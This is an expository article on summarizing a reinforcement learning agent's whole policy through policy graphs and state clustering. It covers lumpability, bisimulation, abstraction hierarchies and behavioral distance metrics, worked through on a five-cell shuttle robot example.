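# Abstract policy graphs and state clustering as summaries of an agent's whole behavior

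## What a summary of a whole policy is

A policy summary is a short description of how an agent behaves across all the situations it meets. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training usually produces a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action. Anyone with access can query the network one situation at a time, but they cannot tell from its weights what the agent does over a whole run, such as whether it heads straight for its goal or circles first.

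Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort explanations by what they describe. Some identify the features behind a single action, and others trace behavior back to the training or to parts of the task. A third group, less studied at the time, describes long-term behavior, and they call these policy-level explanations. Two kinds of policy-level summary matter most here. An example-based summary shows a person a few selected moments or clips. A pooled summary uses all the recorded behavior. It merges similar situations into a few groups and shows how the agent moves between them, usually as a graph.

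### The agent and its task

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition probability P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also assumes that the agent's observations fully reveal the state (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), which is not true of an agent whose camera covers only half a room.

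The agent's policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one draws from a probability distribution. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. The value function is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on:

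V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the run starts in s ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function can help a summary group states that belong together. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, reason that states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike.

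Fixing the policy simplifies the model a good deal. The choice of action is no longer open, so one can average over it:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

This leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. If the rewards are kept, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it a Markov reward process. An observer can then ask how often the chain visits each state, how long it takes on average to get from one state to another, and where it loops.

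When there are few states, you can draw the chain as a graph, with states as nodes and possible moves as edges. With many states, the graph becomes too large. In *CAPS* (2022), McCalmon, Le and colleagues note that drawing a single 100-step episode directly could need 100 nodes, one for every state the agent passed through. Many tasks have far more states than any recording will include.

### From recorded runs to a graph

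A policy graph summarizes an agent's whole policy by merging states into groups. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the original states ground states and the merged groups abstract states. The graph's nodes are abstract states, and its edges are labeled with the agent's actions and transition probabilities.

1. Record transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. McCalmon and colleagues get by with fewer than 500 steps. Topin and Veloso also accept transitions left over from training, after discarding those in which the finished policy would now act differently.
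2. Map every recorded state to an abstract state. The methods differ most at this step. The map may come from a clustering algorithm, from a series of splits on important features, or from predicates that a person writes by hand, such as "the agent holds a dish".
3. Count the moves. If the agent was in group A on 200 recorded steps and 50 of those steps ended in group B, the edge from A to B gets the probability 50/200, or 0.25.
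4. Label the nodes and edges so that a person can read them. Topin and Veloso write the action beside the node. McCalmon and colleagues move it to the edge and use the node for a description in words.

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) store two distributions at the third step. P(s) is the share of time the agent spends in abstract state s, and P(s′, a | s) is the chance that the agent takes action a in s and lands in s′. They also advise keeping the raw recordings, since the person asking the questions may later want a different map.

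Topin and Veloso explain that because the counting step averages over states that can behave differently, the probability on an edge is correct for a state drawn at random from the group but may be wrong for every particular state in it. Reading the graph more than one step ahead also requires assuming that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. They call this a simplifying assumption and accept that it introduces error. The error vanishes when the grouping is lumpable, meaning that all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups.

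Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and reliability. A richer description of each state gives the reader more information, but it spreads the same recordings over more nodes, so the estimate at each node gets worse. The problem is harder because the situations that most need explaining are often rare. If a node is based on ten recorded visits, and the agent takes a certain branch from there one time in ten, the branch will be missing from the graph about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

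### Fidelity

The most common test of a summary is its fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that the summary predicts correctly. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

F = (1/|S|) · Σₛ 1{ π̂(s) = π(s) }

where π is the agent's policy, π̂ is the policy read off from the summary, and the term in braces counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. For a policy graph, π̂(s) is typically the commonest action in the node that contains s.

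The score depends on which states the sum runs over. The formula counts each state in the set once. McCalmon and colleagues instead run the agent for about 2,000 steps and take the proportion of its actions that match the graph, so states the agent visits often count more. A summary can therefore score well under their version while getting every rare situation wrong. Both versions compare one action at a time, and neither tests the graph's prediction of where the agent will be ten steps later.

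### A robot on five cells

A small example shows how much these properties can differ. In a corridor of five cells, a robot goes to cell 5, picks up a parcel, carries it to cell 1, drops it and starts again. Picking up and dropping happen on arrival and take no extra time. The state is the robot's cell and whether it is carrying a parcel. The policy and the corridor are both deterministic, so the robot repeats the same eight states forever.

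| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| cell 1, empty | right | cell 2, empty |
| cell 2, empty | right | cell 3, empty |
| cell 3, empty | right | cell 4, empty |
| cell 4, empty | right | cell 5, carrying |
| cell 5, carrying | left | cell 4, carrying |
| cell 4, carrying | left | cell 3, carrying |
| cell 3, carrying | left | cell 2, carrying |
| cell 2, carrying | left | cell 1, empty |

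Suppose first that the summary groups states by cell and ignores the flag, so the graph has five nodes. In each cycle the robot leaves cell 3 twice, once to the right and once to the left, so both edges get probability 1/2. The same holds for cells 2 and 4. Each end cell has only one outgoing edge, with probability 1. These probabilities match the robot's one-step frequencies. A long random walk on the graph also visits the cells at the same rates as the robot, spending 1/8 of its steps in each end cell and 1/4 in each of the others.

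Yet the graph describes a random walk, in which the robot tosses a coin at every inner cell. Let h(k) be the average number of steps that the graph implies from cell k to cell 5. Then h(5) = 0 and h(1) = 1 + h(2), and for the inner cells

h(k) = 1 + ½h(k−1) + ½h(k+1)

The solution is h(k) = 16 − (k−1)², which gives 16, 15, 12, 7 and 0 for the five cells. From cell 1, the graph predicts 16 steps on average, but the robot always takes 4.

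Some averages would not expose the mistake. For example, the mean gap between two visits to cell 1 is 8 steps both in the graph and in reality. But in the graph only one in four trips from cell 1 reaches cell 5 before returning, so a forecast of deliveries based on the graph would be a quarter of the true number. The graph is wrong because the grouping dropped the flag, which was the one fact that determined the robot's direction.

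The loss does lower fidelity. The graph predicts the right action in the two end cells. Each of the three inner cells covers two states with opposite actions, so the graph's prediction is right for only one of them. It is therefore correct in 2 + 3 = 5 of the 8 states, a fidelity of 62.5%.

Grouping by the flag instead gives two nodes, "empty" and "carrying", with four states each. The robot always moves right when empty and left when carrying, so fidelity is 100%. One in four of the steps that start in "empty" ends in "carrying", and vice versa, so each node has an edge of probability 1/4 to the other and a loop of probability 3/4 to itself. The mean trip length is 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4 steps, which is also correct.

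This time the graph gets the spread of trip lengths wrong. In the graph, the chance of leaving a node is 1/4 at every step, however long the robot has been there, so a trip of n steps has probability (3/4)ⁿ⁻¹ · 1/4. A quarter of all trips would last a single step, and a tenth would last more than eight. Only about 10.5% would take exactly four steps, the length of every trip the robot has made. A reader who trusted the graph would conclude that the robot is erratic. The fidelity score is still perfect because the error affects when the robot arrives, not what it does on the way.

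Keeping both cell and flag gives eight nodes, with every edge at probability 1, and removes all the errors. Eight nodes are manageable, but in a task with millions of states someone has to decide what to drop, and the two groupings above illustrate that choice. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) compare two such maps for an agent that crosses four connected rooms to reach a goal in one corner. Grouping positions by the agent's action yields four sets (up, down, left, right) scattered over the whole grid. Their own method groups positions that the agent's likely paths connect, and it recovers the rooms, with the doors as intermediate goals. They consider the action groups precise but too granular for a person to see the plan. Grouping by room has the same drawback seen in the corridor, because an agent heading for a door needs different moves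 from different parts of the room, so no single action can label the node.

Fidelity is also unreliable outside toy corridors. Qian and colleagues fitted simple models to the recorded decisions of trained agents, then let the models act in the agents' place. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a decision tree agreed with one agent on 78.0% of states and a logistic regression on 73.0%. Despite its higher fidelity, the tree achieved only 45.6% of the agent's return (its total reward), while the regression achieved 198.4%. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That goes too far for judging a summary, because a model that achieves twice the agent's return may be a better pilot but does not represent the agent's behavior well. These models are not policy graphs, but the weakness is in fidelity itself, which counts a wrong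 action just above the ground the same as one high up, even though the first does more harm.

### Pooled summaries and example clips

The alternative to pooling is to show examples of the agent's behavior. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) formally defines an example-based summary as a set of k trajectories, each a run of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them. People have limited time to watch, so k has to be small, and the difficulty is choosing which trajectories to show. A well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks states where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome.

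A pooled summary can show several things that k clips cannot, most plainly how often something happens. Suppose a fault made the shuttle robot turn back during one in fifty of its empty visits to cell 3. An eight-node graph built from a long recording would show an extra edge there with a probability of about 0.02. Five randomly chosen clips, each covering one such visit, would miss the fault about nine times out of ten (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Selecting clips by importance might include it, but a viewer would still not know how often it happened. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues similarly warn that people who infer an agent's intentions from a few interactions risk the anecdotal fallacy unless they check against many more.

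A graph shows a policy's loops and branches directly. A loop appears as a cycle, and a fork is marked with the share of cases that went each way. Clips can contain the pieces of a loop without making clear that they connect. Milani and colleagues make this objection to selecting moments by importance. Such selection tends to pick out extreme moments, which is useful where mistakes have serious consequences, but it does not help a person understand how the moments fit together, especially when they are far apart in time.

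Pooling also shows which states the record covers. Five cells and two values of the flag make ten possible combinations, and the robot's record contains eight. The missing two are an empty robot in cell 5 and a loaded one in cell 1. Such gaps are easy to find in a list of nodes, but the list doesn't show why they exist. Here the rules of the task exclude both states, but in a larger task a state may be missing only because the recording was too short, and the graph then has no information about how the agent would act there.

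Clips keep the concrete sequence of steps. Eight consecutive steps of the shuttle robot are enough to show it going out, coming back and never turning in mid-corridor, and neither of the two coarse graphs contains that information. A clip also preserves details that the designer of the groups did not think to include, but it doesn't show whether the other trips look the same. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of summary teaches people more about an agent, and the answer may well depend on what they need to know.

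## When merging states loses nothing (1960 to 2006)

Both coarse graphs of the shuttle robot were wrong because each merged states that lead to different places. An exact test for this error goes back to *Finite Markov Chains* by Kemeny and Snell (1976), a textbook first published in 1960. Over the following decades, researchers extended the test from Markov chains to decision processes, mainly so that a computer could plan with fewer states. The planning version is too strict in one way and too lax in another for explaining a trained agent.

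### Lumpable Markov chains

Suppose an observer of a Markov chain sees only which group the current state belongs to. The sequence of groups need not be a Markov chain, because earlier groups can indicate which state in the current group the chain is in, and so where it will go next. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, restate Kemeny and Snell's definition, under which a chain is lumpable with respect to a grouping if, for every starting distribution, the sequence of groups is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities do not depend on that distribution.

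The definition covers runs of any length, but checking it takes only one step of lookahead. The chain is lumpable exactly when, for every pair of groups A and B (including A paired with itself), the sum

Σ_{s′∈B} P(s′ | s)

has the same value for all states s in A. That value becomes the probability on the edge from A to B. In matrix form the condition is VUPV = PV, where P is the transition matrix, V records which group each state belongs to, and U averages over the states of a group. The product PV lists each state's chance of moving to each group, so the equation requires that averaging those chances within a group changes nothing.

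In Kemeny and Snell's weather example, the probability that the next day is nice is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so the two can merge into "bad weather". The mean wait for a nice day is 4 days from either state, and the merged chain gives 4 as well.

They also study weak lumpability, which requires only that at least one starting distribution makes the sequence of groups a Markov chain. One of their examples has three states and merges the last two. The merged sequence is a Markov chain if the third state starts out exactly twice as likely as the second. It is not if the chain starts in the third state, because the chance of leaving the merged group next is 0 after one more step in the group and 35/48 after two.

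The starting distribution matters for graphs built from counts in a long recording, because the counts weight each state by how often the agent visits it. For chains that could be in any state after enough steps, Kemeny and Snell prove that if merging is exact for at least one starting distribution, it is also exact for the long-run visiting distribution. So a counted graph may be exact for an agent in its usual routine but wrong after an unusual start.

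Matching visit rates don't show whether merging states lost information. A graph built from counts in a long enough recording reproduces the share of time spent in each group, however the states are grouped. That is why the five-cell graph matched the robot's visit rates even though it described a random walk.

### Bisimulation and model minimization

In an MDP the agent can choose among several actions, so the one-step condition has to hold for each of them. Larsen and Skou gave the condition in this form in 1991, for probabilistic systems with labeled actions. Their probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence between states under which equivalent states have, for every action, the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. The idea of bisimulation came from the study of concurrent computer systems, as Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) recount in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics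 for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. For an MDP one adds rewards. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group B,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_{s′∈B} P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′∈B} P(s′ | s₂, a)

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example of merging states that are not bisimilar. From the first state, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. State 2a always leads to state 3, and 2b always leads to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged into one node, the probability of going from that node to state 3 is 1 after action a and 0 after action b. One can still label the edge with an average probability, but that average depends on how heavily each state is weighted, which it would not if the states were bisimilar.

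Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find the smallest model of this kind, and published a fuller treatment with Greig in 2003. If a planner finds the best policy for the reduced MDP and gives every original state the action of its group, the result is optimal in the original task. Their method, partition refinement, starts with large groups and splits them only when forced to:

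1. Start from a partition that already separates the states one wants to tell apart. For planning, this means grouping states by their rewards.
2. Take two groups B and C and an action. For each state in C, compute the probability that the action leads into B.
3. If these probabilities differ, split C into the largest subgroups whose states share one value.
4. Repeat until no group needs splitting, whichever group and action one tests it against.

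The algorithm only separates states that belong in different final groups. At every stage, B is a union of groups from the final partition. If two states had equal chances of reaching each of those final groups, they would also have equal chances of reaching B, so a mismatch on B proves that they belong apart. The order of the splits therefore does not affect the final partition, and every starting partition has exactly one coarsest lossless refinement. The number of splits grows linearly with the number of final groups, and the number of checks grows quadratically. Order does affect speed, and in *Using Splitter Ordering Heuristics to Improve Bisimulation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Mohagheghi and Salehi (2025) are still looking for faster ways to run such refinements in software that verifies computer systems.

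Dean and Givan's example has three true-or-false variables, A, B and C, and so eight states. The reward depends only on A. Whether A is true at the next step depends on A and, when A is false, also on B. B is true with probability 0.7 at every step, and C influences only itself. Refinement starts with two groups, "A true" and "A false". In the "A false" group, the chance that A becomes true depends on B, so that group splits in two. Every group then passes the test, and the three groups can replace the eight states.

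Dropping whole variables is simpler, but here it leaves four groups, because it has to keep B even where A is true and B has no effect. The three groups need more complicated descriptions. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest lossless partition is NP-hard when logical formulas describe the groups, and they attribute the difficulty to keeping those formulas as simple as possible. A lossless graph with few nodes can therefore still be hard to label.

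### Five abstractions, from finest to coarsest

Bisimulation preserves more than planning requires. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) organized the known ways of merging states into a hierarchy of five types. Most of them use the action value Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Q* is this value when the later actions are optimal. One grouping is finer than another if it never merges states that the other keeps apart.

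The table runs from finest to coarsest. Its last column follows the summary in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman).

| Abstraction | What merged states have in common | Is a plan made on the merged model optimal in the original? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | rewards and transition probabilities between groups, for every action (bisimulation) | yes |
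| φ_Qπ | action values under every policy | yes |
| φ_Q* | optimal action values, for every action | yes |
| φ_a* | a best action and its value | yes |
| φ_π* | a best action | not always |

The step from φ_model to φ_Qπ holds only for policies that act the same way in merged states. Otherwise, two states with identical rewards and transitions can still have different values.

Planning fails with the coarsest abstraction, φ_π*, because states with the same best action can be at very different distances from the goal, and a planner that averages over them can rank the actions wrongly. Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, finds an optimal policy with any of the three finest abstractions. With φ_a*, the estimates may never settle, although the policy they imply is still optimal. With φ_π*, they can settle on values that imply a bad policy.

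Walsh and colleagues compare the three coarsest types in a small grid world where each state has a position (X and Y), a color and a counter. One action raises the color number, and it carries a larger penalty the higher the number already is. The value of that action depends on the color, so φ_Q* has to keep color along with X and Y. Changing the color is never the best action, so φ_a* drops it and keeps only the position. φ_π* keeps only X, which is enough to specify the best action but not to find it by planning.

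For the shuttle robot, the hierarchy offers nothing between keeping all eight visited states separate and merging them into two. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, its policy is optimal. Each of the eight states is a different number of steps from the next delivery, so their values all differ, and φ_a* and everything finer keep them separate. φ_π* merges them into "empty" and "carrying", which gives the two-node graph with perfect fidelity but the wrong trip lengths.

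### What a summary of one policy needs

A planner's model must be right about every available action, because the planner has not yet chosen among them. A summary describes an agent whose choices are already fixed, so only the transitions of the Markov chain produced by those choices matter. Suppose two rooms are identical except that one has a trapdoor the agent never opens. A planner has to keep the rooms separate, but a summary of this agent can merge them without losing any information about what it does.

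Dean and Givan also minimized models for one fixed policy. They altered the MDP so that any action the policy would not choose leaves the state unchanged, and then refined as before. They did this to compute the policy's values with less work, but values are not enough for an explanation.

To see why, suppose the shuttle robot gets a reward of 1 for each pickup as well as each delivery. An empty robot in cell 1 and a loaded one in cell 5 are both four steps from their next reward, with the same pattern of rewards after it, so the two states have equal value. The other six states pair up in the same way. The four pairs form a cycle, each leading to the next with probability 1, so the grouping is lumpable and predicts exactly when each reward comes. But the robot moves right in one state of each pair and left in the other, so fidelity is 50%. Topin and Veloso expect that an agent probably treats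 states of similar value alike, which is false here for every pair.

So a lossless policy graph has to preserve the actions and the transitions together. For merged states s₁ and s₂, every action a and every group B, this means

π(a | s₁) · Σ_{s′∈B} P(s′ | s₁, a) = π(a | s₂) · Σ_{s′∈B} P(s′ | s₂, a)

Each side is the chance that the agent takes action a and lands in B. Summing over all groups shows that merged states have the same action probabilities, and summing over all actions shows that the chain is lumpable.

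The first of these consequences is unavoidable. Vereecken and colleagues prove that any policy defined on groups must use the same action distribution in every state in a group. If the agent behaves differently in two merged states, no choice of labels will make the graph reproduce its behavior.

Bisimulation does not guarantee this, because it concerns the task and not the agent. If a lamp in the corridor has no effect on the robot's movements or rewards, merging "lamp on" with "lamp off" is harmless for planning. But a neural network could have accidentally learned to turn back when the lamp is on, and the merged graph would hide that habit. Revealing such habits is a large part of what an explanation is for, so the smallest model for planning is a risky basis for a policy graph. It is safe when the policy depends only on information that the abstraction keeps, as Zhang and colleagues assume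 when they connect a policy to an environment.

### Refining the shuttle robot

Partition refinement also finds the coarsest lossless policy graph. The starting partition now groups states by the agent's action, and the splits use only the transitions the policy produces. For the robot, E3 means "cell 3, empty" and C3 means "cell 3, carrying". The robot moves right in all four E states and left in all four C states.

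| Round | Groups at the end of the round |
|---|---|
| Start | {E1, E2, E3, E4}, {C5, C4, C3, C2} |
| 1 | {E1, E2, E3}, {E4}, {C5, C4, C3}, {C2} |
| 2 | {E1, E2}, {E3}, {E4}, {C5, C4}, {C3}, {C2} |
| 3 | {E1}, {E2}, {E3}, {E4}, {C5}, {C4}, {C3}, {C2} |

In the first round, E4 separates from the other empty states because it leads to a state where the robot moves left, and C2 separates from the other carrying states because it leads to a state where the robot moves right. E3 now leads to a different group from E1 and E2, so it splits off in the second round, as does C3. The third round divides the last two pairs. The coarsest lossless summary therefore has eight nodes, one for each original state.

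At the start, two states share a group if the robot takes the same action in both. After the first round, its next two actions must match, and each later round adds one more. When everything is deterministic, all the states in a lossless node must lead to the same entire sequence of future actions. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the robot would pass through 1,998 states and the lossless graph would need all of them, even though the rule "right when empty, left when carrying" would not have changed. The size of a lossless graph therefore depends on how long the agent's routines are as well as how complicated they are.

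A weaker condition than bisimulation does not help in this case. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with trace equivalence, which depends only on the probabilities of observation sequences. If the observations are the robot's moves, its eight states still produce eight different sequences. No Markov graph with one action per node can reproduce a repeating cycle of four moves right and four moves left with fewer than eight nodes, because a node used at two points in the cycle would have to be followed by two different sequences of moves.

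An agent in a task with millions of states will usually have routines much longer than eight steps, so a graph of ten or twenty nodes, small enough to read at a glance, will almost certainly lose information.

### Where lossless merging does compress

The robot is an unfavorable case for merging because its description contains nothing superfluous. Adding 20 true-or-false features that affect neither the task nor the robot's choices, such as the state of 20 lamps it ignores, gives 8 × 2²⁰ states, about 8.4 million, which refinement merges back into eight. In a task with rich observations, merging could remove most of the states without losing any information. It cannot shorten the routine itself, and without redundant features it may have no effect. The code repository *mdp abstraction* by ondrejbiza includes a five-state picking task in which bisimulation merges no states, and a variant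 with four duplicate states in which it merges only each duplicate with its original.

Randomness can also make a merged graph exact. The two-node graph of the robot would be exact if every step of a trip had the same 1/4 chance of being the last. Similarly, if an agent is waiting for a signal that has the same chance of arriving at each step, all its waiting states can share one node, however long it has waited.

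Merging states removes distinctions that make no difference, but it cannot by itself exploit symmetries that would allow further simplification. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking. To advance the free leg, a walker commands the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted. The two commands serve the same function under different names, so capturing the symmetry also requires renaming the actions.

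The shuttle robot has such a symmetry. If "forward" means right when empty and left when carrying, the robot always moves forward. Refinement from action groups would then stop immediately at a single node, which is lossless but contains no information about trips. Refinement can instead start by separating steps that end in a pickup or delivery from steps that do not. Two rounds of splitting then give four groups, the same four pairs that had 50% fidelity before. With the renamed action, they have 100% fidelity and the graph has half as many nodes, provided that the reader also gets the rule for translating "forward" back into left and right.

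All of this depends on exact equality, which real agents rarely have. A stochastic network may choose an action with probability 0.731 in one state and 0.732 in another, and refinement will permanently separate the two states. Probabilities estimated from recordings also differ by chance, even where the true ones are equal. Tolerating small differences can avoid these splits, but it makes the smallest model harder to find. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) gives a fast algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent, and proves that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard.

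## Measuring how different two states are (2004 to 2026)

Exact bisimulation separates two states if their probabilities differ at all, however slightly. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows gradually as their rewards and transitions differ more. Anyone grouping states can then choose how large a distance to allow within a group.

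Their example has four states, s, t, u and v, and a single action. Only v can give a reward. The agent moves from s to u with probability p and from t to u with probability q, and otherwise moves to v. If the reward in v is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, however small, v is not bisimilar to any of the others, and s and t are bisimilar only if p equals q.

### A distance built from rewards and transitions

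In its simplest form, the distance between states s and t satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ]

For each action, the difference between two states is the difference in their immediate rewards plus the discounted difference between their distributions over next states. The distance between the states is the largest of these sums.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance. It is the least total work needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other by moving probability between states. The work for each move is the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states.

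The definition is circular because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors. To solve it, one starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. The first round captures differences in immediate reward, and each later round adds the effect of one more step, as in partition refinement. The remaining error shrinks by the factor γ each round, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of the largest possible distance after 44 rounds.

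Suppose v gives a reward of 1 at every step, the agent stays in u or v once it gets there, and γ is 0.9. Then d(u, v) = 1 + 0.9 · d(u, v), so d(u, v) = 10. If p is 0.731 and q is 0.732, turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.001 of probability over a distance of 10. The distance between s and t is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.009, out of a maximum of 10.

Ferns and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ:

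|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

They also use it to group states, by picking a few seed states and assigning to each the states within a distance ε of it. On the scale used here, a group's value in the merged model differs from any member's value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, the true error was smaller than this bound.

They also tried a distance based on total variation, which was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It doesn't account for how similar the next states are, so sending the agent to a nearly identical state counts as much as sending it to a completely different one. At high discount factors, the distance jumped from merging nothing to merging everything, which makes it a poor tool for choosing a level of detail.

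The Wasserstein version takes a lot of computation. A thousand states form about 500,000 pairs, and every round requires solving a separate transport problem for each pair and action. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) gives a worst-case running time of order n³ log n for one such problem with n states.

### How much reward approximate merging can cost

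*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) bounds how much reward an agent loses if it plans on a merged model and follows that plan in the original task. Two states may merge when a chosen quantity differs between them by at most ε for every action, and the paper gives bounds for four such quantities. In the table, rewards lie between 0 and 1, n is the number of states, and m is the number of actions. The constant k limits how much the sums used to compute the shares in the last two rows may differ between merged states.

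| Quantity that must be similar | Largest possible loss of value |
|---|---|
| optimal action values | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| rewards and transition probabilities between groups | 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³ |
| each action's share of the exponentiated action values | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + εk + k) / (1 − γ)² |
| each action's share of the action values | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + k) / (1 − γ)² |

No state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound above that figure adds no information. With γ at 0.9, the first bound is useful only for ε below 0.05, and the second, in a task with 1,000 states, only for ε below about 0.0000056.

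Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. In Taxi, a grid task in which the agent delivers passengers, Abel and colleagues merged states with similar optimal action values and set γ to 0.95. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, the merged model was smaller and the plan lost no value, although at 0.02 the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Beyond 0.025, performance fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the task having a goal, since the agent gets no reward at all once merging removes a fact it needs to reach that goal. In a randomly generated task with 100 states, exact merging did not shrink the model, but as ε increased, the model shrank and the plan gradually lost value.

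All these bounds concern reward, so, like exact bisimulation, they can permit a merger that hides an agent's habits.

### Following the policy instead of every action

The distance of Ferns and colleagues takes the maximum over all actions, including those the agent never chooses. In *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Castro (2019) calls this pessimism and gives an extreme example. Two states have the same optimal value, 10K, where K is a reward of any size, but the best action is a in one and b in the other. The formula compares each action only with the same action in the other state, so it puts the states 10K apart.

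Castro's on-policy distance averages over the policy's own choices:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ · W( P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t) )

Here R_π(s) is the expected immediate reward in s under the policy, and P_π is the Markov chain that the policy produces. A trapdoor that the agent never opens no longer affects the distance. d_π also bounds the difference in value under this policy: |V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t).

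When the task and the policy are both deterministic, the distance can be computed without solving a transport problem, by running the agent from both states and adding up the discounted differences in reward at each step. Castro also trains a neural network to estimate the distance from descriptions of the two states, so the distance can be used in deterministic tasks with continuous states. But an estimate may fall below the true distance, and then the bound on values no longer holds.

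This distance compares rewards and not actions, which is a problem for a summary of behavior. If the shuttle robot gets a reward of 1 for each pickup and each delivery, its outward and return visits to cell 3 have the same future rewards, but the robot moves in opposite directions. The distance between the two visits is zero, so any method that merges states at distance zero would put them in the same node.

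### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference in actions where the difference in rewards had stood. They call the result the policy similarity metric:

d(s, t) = D( π(· | s), π(· | t) ) + γ · W( P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t) )

For a finite set of actions, D is the total variation between the two action distributions. If the policy is deterministic, D is 0 when the actions match and 1 when they differ. Agarwal and colleagues define the metric for an optimal policy because they want agents to perform well in unfamiliar versions of a task. A summary would use the agent's actual policy, including its mistakes.

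From cell 1 on the way out, the shuttle robot makes four moves right and then four left. From cell 2 it makes three right, four left and one right. The two sequences differ at the fourth and eighth moves of every cycle, so with γ = 0.9 the distance is

(0.9³ + 0.9⁷) / (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 2.12

The outward and return visits to cell 3 differ at every move, so the distance between them is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the largest possible. The table compares the two measures, again with a reward at both ends of the corridor.

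| Pair of states | On-policy distance (rewards) | Policy similarity metric (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| cell 1 and cell 2, both empty | 4.48 | 2.12 |
| cell 1 and cell 3, both empty | 4.74 | 4.48 |
| cell 4, empty, and cell 5, carrying | 5.03 | 2.91 |
| cell 3, empty, and cell 3, carrying | 0 | 10 |

The third row shows a limitation of the new measure. The robot moves right from cell 4 when empty and left from cell 5 when carrying, yet the measure places these two states closer together than cells 1 and 3 on the way out, where the robot moves right in both. The first two states are consecutive in the routine, so their future moves are nearly the same apart from a shift of one step. A clustering method with a tolerance of 3 could put them in one node and lose fidelity.

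With a deterministic policy, a tolerance below 1 prevents merging states where the policy takes different actions, because a disagreement about the present action adds 1 to the distance. But the robot's two closest states are 2.12 apart, so a tolerance below 1 merges nothing. A practical method could first group the states by action, then use the distance only within each group.

With a stochastic policy, it may still be a mistake to merge two states at distance zero. Suppose the agent chooses between actions a and b with equal probability in both states. In the first state, a leads to the kitchen and b to the hall, and in the second these outcomes are swapped. The states have the same action probabilities and the same chances of reaching each room, so the distance between them is zero. But if they were merged, a graph that labels its edges with actions would be wrong about where each action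 leads from either state. A distance for policy graphs would have to compare the joint distribution of action and next state.

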